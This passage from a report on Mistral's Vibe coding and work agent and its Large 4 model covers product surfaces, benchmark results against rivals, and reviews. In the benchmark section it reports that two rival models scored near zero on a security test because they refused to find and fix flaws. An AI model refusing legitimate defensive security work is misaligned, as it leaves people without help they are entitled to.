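The app doesn't replace the older versions. Mistral's *Choose CLI, VS Code, web, or Desktop sessions* explains that all four share a core engine but can have different tools and prompts. The same request may therefore produce different results in the app and the terminal. Developers can start a session in the CLI and continue it in the VS Code extension. Only the CLI can run from a script with nobody present, for example in the checks a company runs whenever its code changes.

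Cornelißen could not find out which plan the app requires, where Mistral runs the cloud sandboxes or how long it keeps the data. The sandbox's files disappear with the session, but Mistral keeps the session history for a period that depends on the plan. Cornelißen sensibly advises companies to start with local sessions, where only requests to the model, and the code they include, leave the machine.

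### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. The model has a trillion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Medium 3.5, which ran Vibe at its launch. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral puts the number at 3,800.

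Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. In early October, Mistral said the model uses 49 billion parameters per token. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion for the finished version. Three weeks of further training would not normally change a model's structure, so the two figures were probably counted differently. One may include the part of the model that processes images, for example.

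Either way, Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters at a time. It does less than half as much computation per token as the dense Medium 3.5, but it needs far more memory. Mistral also released a quantised version, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. According to Stanciuc, this version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. A bank could install these in its data centre, but a ten-person department would almost certainly use Mistral's servers.

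Mistral says the model can take in a million tokens at once, about four times as many as Medium 3.5. If a line of code averages ten tokens, it can hold about 100,000 lines instead of 25,000. An agent would still rarely load a whole program, because doing so would soon use up the user's allowance. The extra room is more useful in long sessions, where search results, test output and earlier decisions accumulate.

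After the preview, Mistral trained the model further and added two settings for how long it reasons. API users can now choose low, medium or high, and Stanciuc reports that Mistral made the high setting 50% more efficient.

### Large 4 and its rivals

Mistral Large 3, the company's previous large model, was far behind some competing models. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, gives the December 2025 model 9 points on an index that combines reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming (*Mistral Large 3*). In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen has 27 billion parameters, 4% as many as Large 3.

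In coding, Large 4 has caught up with the leading Chinese open models. The table shows results that Mistral published with the model's weights. The first test is part of Artificial Analysis's coding index. The second is a private benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Artificial Analysis compiles the third score itself.

| Test | What the model has to do | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
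|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete programming tasks in a terminal | 41% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes good enough for a project's maintainer to accept | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Find, reproduce and fix security flaws | 51% | 36% | 57% | 41% |

Large 4 leads its closest rival by one point or less in the first two tests, so "level with" is a fairer description than "ahead of". The low scores on FrontierCode suggest that a developer should expect to correct or reject much of what any of these models writes for a hard task.

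In its summary of the release, Mistral says that Large 4 leads open models in both coding and defensive security. But in Mistral's own chart, two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, score higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index. Mistral has a better argument for security teams in its October announcement, where it says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one of the index's tests because they refused the task. Those scores are little evidence of the models' ability, but a company that needs to reproduce a flaw in its own software can't use a model that refuses to help.

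Artificial Analysis also combines several tests in a Coding Agent Index. Large 4 scored 48%, about the same as GLM-5.3, but used 47% fewer tokens per task, which helps anyone who pays by the token or has a limited allowance.

The index also casts some doubt on how much the model improved after the preview. In early October, Large 4 scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests understanding of a code repository, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. Mistral gave the combined score as 49.8%, the average of the three. By the end of the month, the Terminal-Bench score had risen 13 points, but the index score had fallen two. If the index is still a simple average of the same tests, the other two scores must have fallen by about nine points on average. The test conditions may have changed, since Artificial Analysis ran the earlier tests privately before it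 launched the public version. But Terminal-Bench alone suggests a larger improvement than the combined scores do.

#### The gap with Claude

Mistral's own tests show that Large 4 is well behind Anthropic's models. Surge AI, which supplies human evaluators, had graders compare pairs of answers to programming requests without knowing which model wrote them. The graders preferred Large 4 in 64% of comparisons with GLM-5.3, 64% with Kimi K3 and 56% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but in only 22% with Claude Opus 5.5.

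Mistral had no reason to exaggerate this defeat, so the result is more convincing than its narrow wins. Anthropic also has a stronger model than Opus 5.5, called Fable. The published results include no model from OpenAI or Google, so they don't show how Large 4 compares with the model behind Codex. They also measure which answer people preferred, and an agent could fix a bug even if its code were less elegant than Claude's.

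Like Medium 3.5's scores, these are only a rough guide to performance on office work. A model that is good at navigating a large program may also be good at following a long email thread, but none of the tests above measures this.

### What reviewers tested

In July, TechRadar published the fullest review of Vibe. The reviewer, Ritoban Mukherjee, used the Pro plan for several weeks for research, drafting and programming. In Work Mode, the agent collected material from connected sources and wrote a structured document in a single run, which Mukherjee found surprisingly efficient. In Code Mode, it built a simple connection to another service's API, tested it and prepared a pull request. Mukherjee had to give it extra direction twice.

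This is good evidence that an ordinary subscriber could get useful work out of Vibe in the summer, but weak evidence of how Vibe compares with other products. The review recommends ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for certain users, but Mukherjee does not report giving them the same tasks. A simple API connection is also much easier than changing a large, old program. The review's clearest criticisms are that the free plan is too limited for a fair trial and that Vibe works less closely with Microsoft's and Google's office software than Copilot and Gemini do. The test predates the desktop app, Large 4 and the merger of Chat and Work.

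In October, Brethof AI's *Mistral Vibe CLI review* recommended version 3.0.1 of the coding agent after a small test on Linux. The reviewers connected it to a model through their own server and ran it without a Mistral account. They liked switching between approval modes with a keyboard shortcut, but had to write the configuration file by hand. They also found that Vibe sends crash reports by default and, once the user has saved a Mistral key, usage data to Mistral. One line in the settings turns both off. The review covers the software around the model and does not rate Mistral's models, so it doesn't show whether Vibe writes good code.

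Vibe attracted much more attention from developers in early December, when a link to its product page reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Labomaru, a Japanese news site, counted 487 points and 166 comments, which shows that developers were curious about the product but not that they liked it.

One developer who took part, Joeri, had spent a week giving Vibe's VS Code extension and Claude Code the same tasks on the same code. According to *Mistral Vibe Coding Agent Review* (Ganglani, 2026), Joeri found the two about equal in conversation, but Vibe did worse on most non-trivial programming tasks. Joeri blamed the model's decisions, not any difficulty in reading a large codebase.

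Ganglani describes the article as a personal test of Vibe against Claude Code and Codex, but admits in the text to not having spent a week with Vibe. The article relies on Joeri's account, Mistral's claims and earlier measurements of other agents. Joeri did not test Codex. Ganglani's summary gives no number of tasks or success rate, so it's hard to tell how large the difference was.

Some of Ganglani's other criticisms are wrong or at least too broad. The article says Vibe has no subagents or plan mode, but the CLI had subagents from January and a planning mode by May. It also describes Vibe as a chatbot with a coding agent added later, whereas Mistral developed the office agent from the coding tool. Joeri's experience still deserves weight because it came from a side-by-side test and matches the graders' preference for Claude. However, it covers only one developer's experience over one week,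 and Joeri knew which agent was which.

A company can run a better test on its own code. The coffee machine company could choose 20 bugs its developers fixed last year and restore the program to its state before each fix. It would give each agent the original bug report, then run the tests the developers wrote at the time. The company would have to remove the later Git history first, because an agent that can read it may find the answer there.

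### From the inbox to the codebase

In May, Mistral AI introduced Vibe as an agent for "long-running, multi-step work", and its first examples involved the user's inbox and calendar. By December, the headline on the product page was "The coding agent for chonky codebases." Smaller text below it described an agent for long tasks that knows the user's information and tools.

The demonstration on the page is also aimed at programmers, even the part set in Work. An engineer explains that a security team has stolen login credentials from the company's document-preview service, and asks how they did it. Vibe searches the web, describes the likely attack and suggests what to fix first. The engineer then opens a Code session, where the agent changes the program, adds eight tests and opens a pull request.

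This illustrates well why one might want work and code in the same product. It does little to support the headline, because the agent changes only three files and finds the faulty code with one search. A change that affected hundreds of files and took several days would have been more convincing.

Large 4 is one likely reason for the new headline, since its strongest published results are in coding. Mistral also had another product, Studio, for companies that want to automate office processes. In a post titled "Le Chonk brings the brains. Studio puts it to work", Mistral promoted Studio for building agents and workflows, and named BNP Paribas and the Spanish bank ABANCA as customers. A bank that wants to process thousands of client files needs something closer to Studio than to an assistant that each employee operates. In ordinary office work, Vibe competes with Microsoft and Google, which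 already supply email and document software.

Mistral kept the work agent but changed what it advertised. It still defined Vibe in its documentation as one agent for productivity and code, and the September merger put Work at the centre of the web and mobile apps. In December, however, readers of the page had to look past the headline and the demonstration to learn that Vibe could also answer email.

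The headline also made Vibe seem new to some readers, although Mistral had released a coding agent under that name almost exactly a year earlier. Labomaru announced the launch of a coding agent, and Ganglani wrote that Mistral had "shipped Vibe this week".
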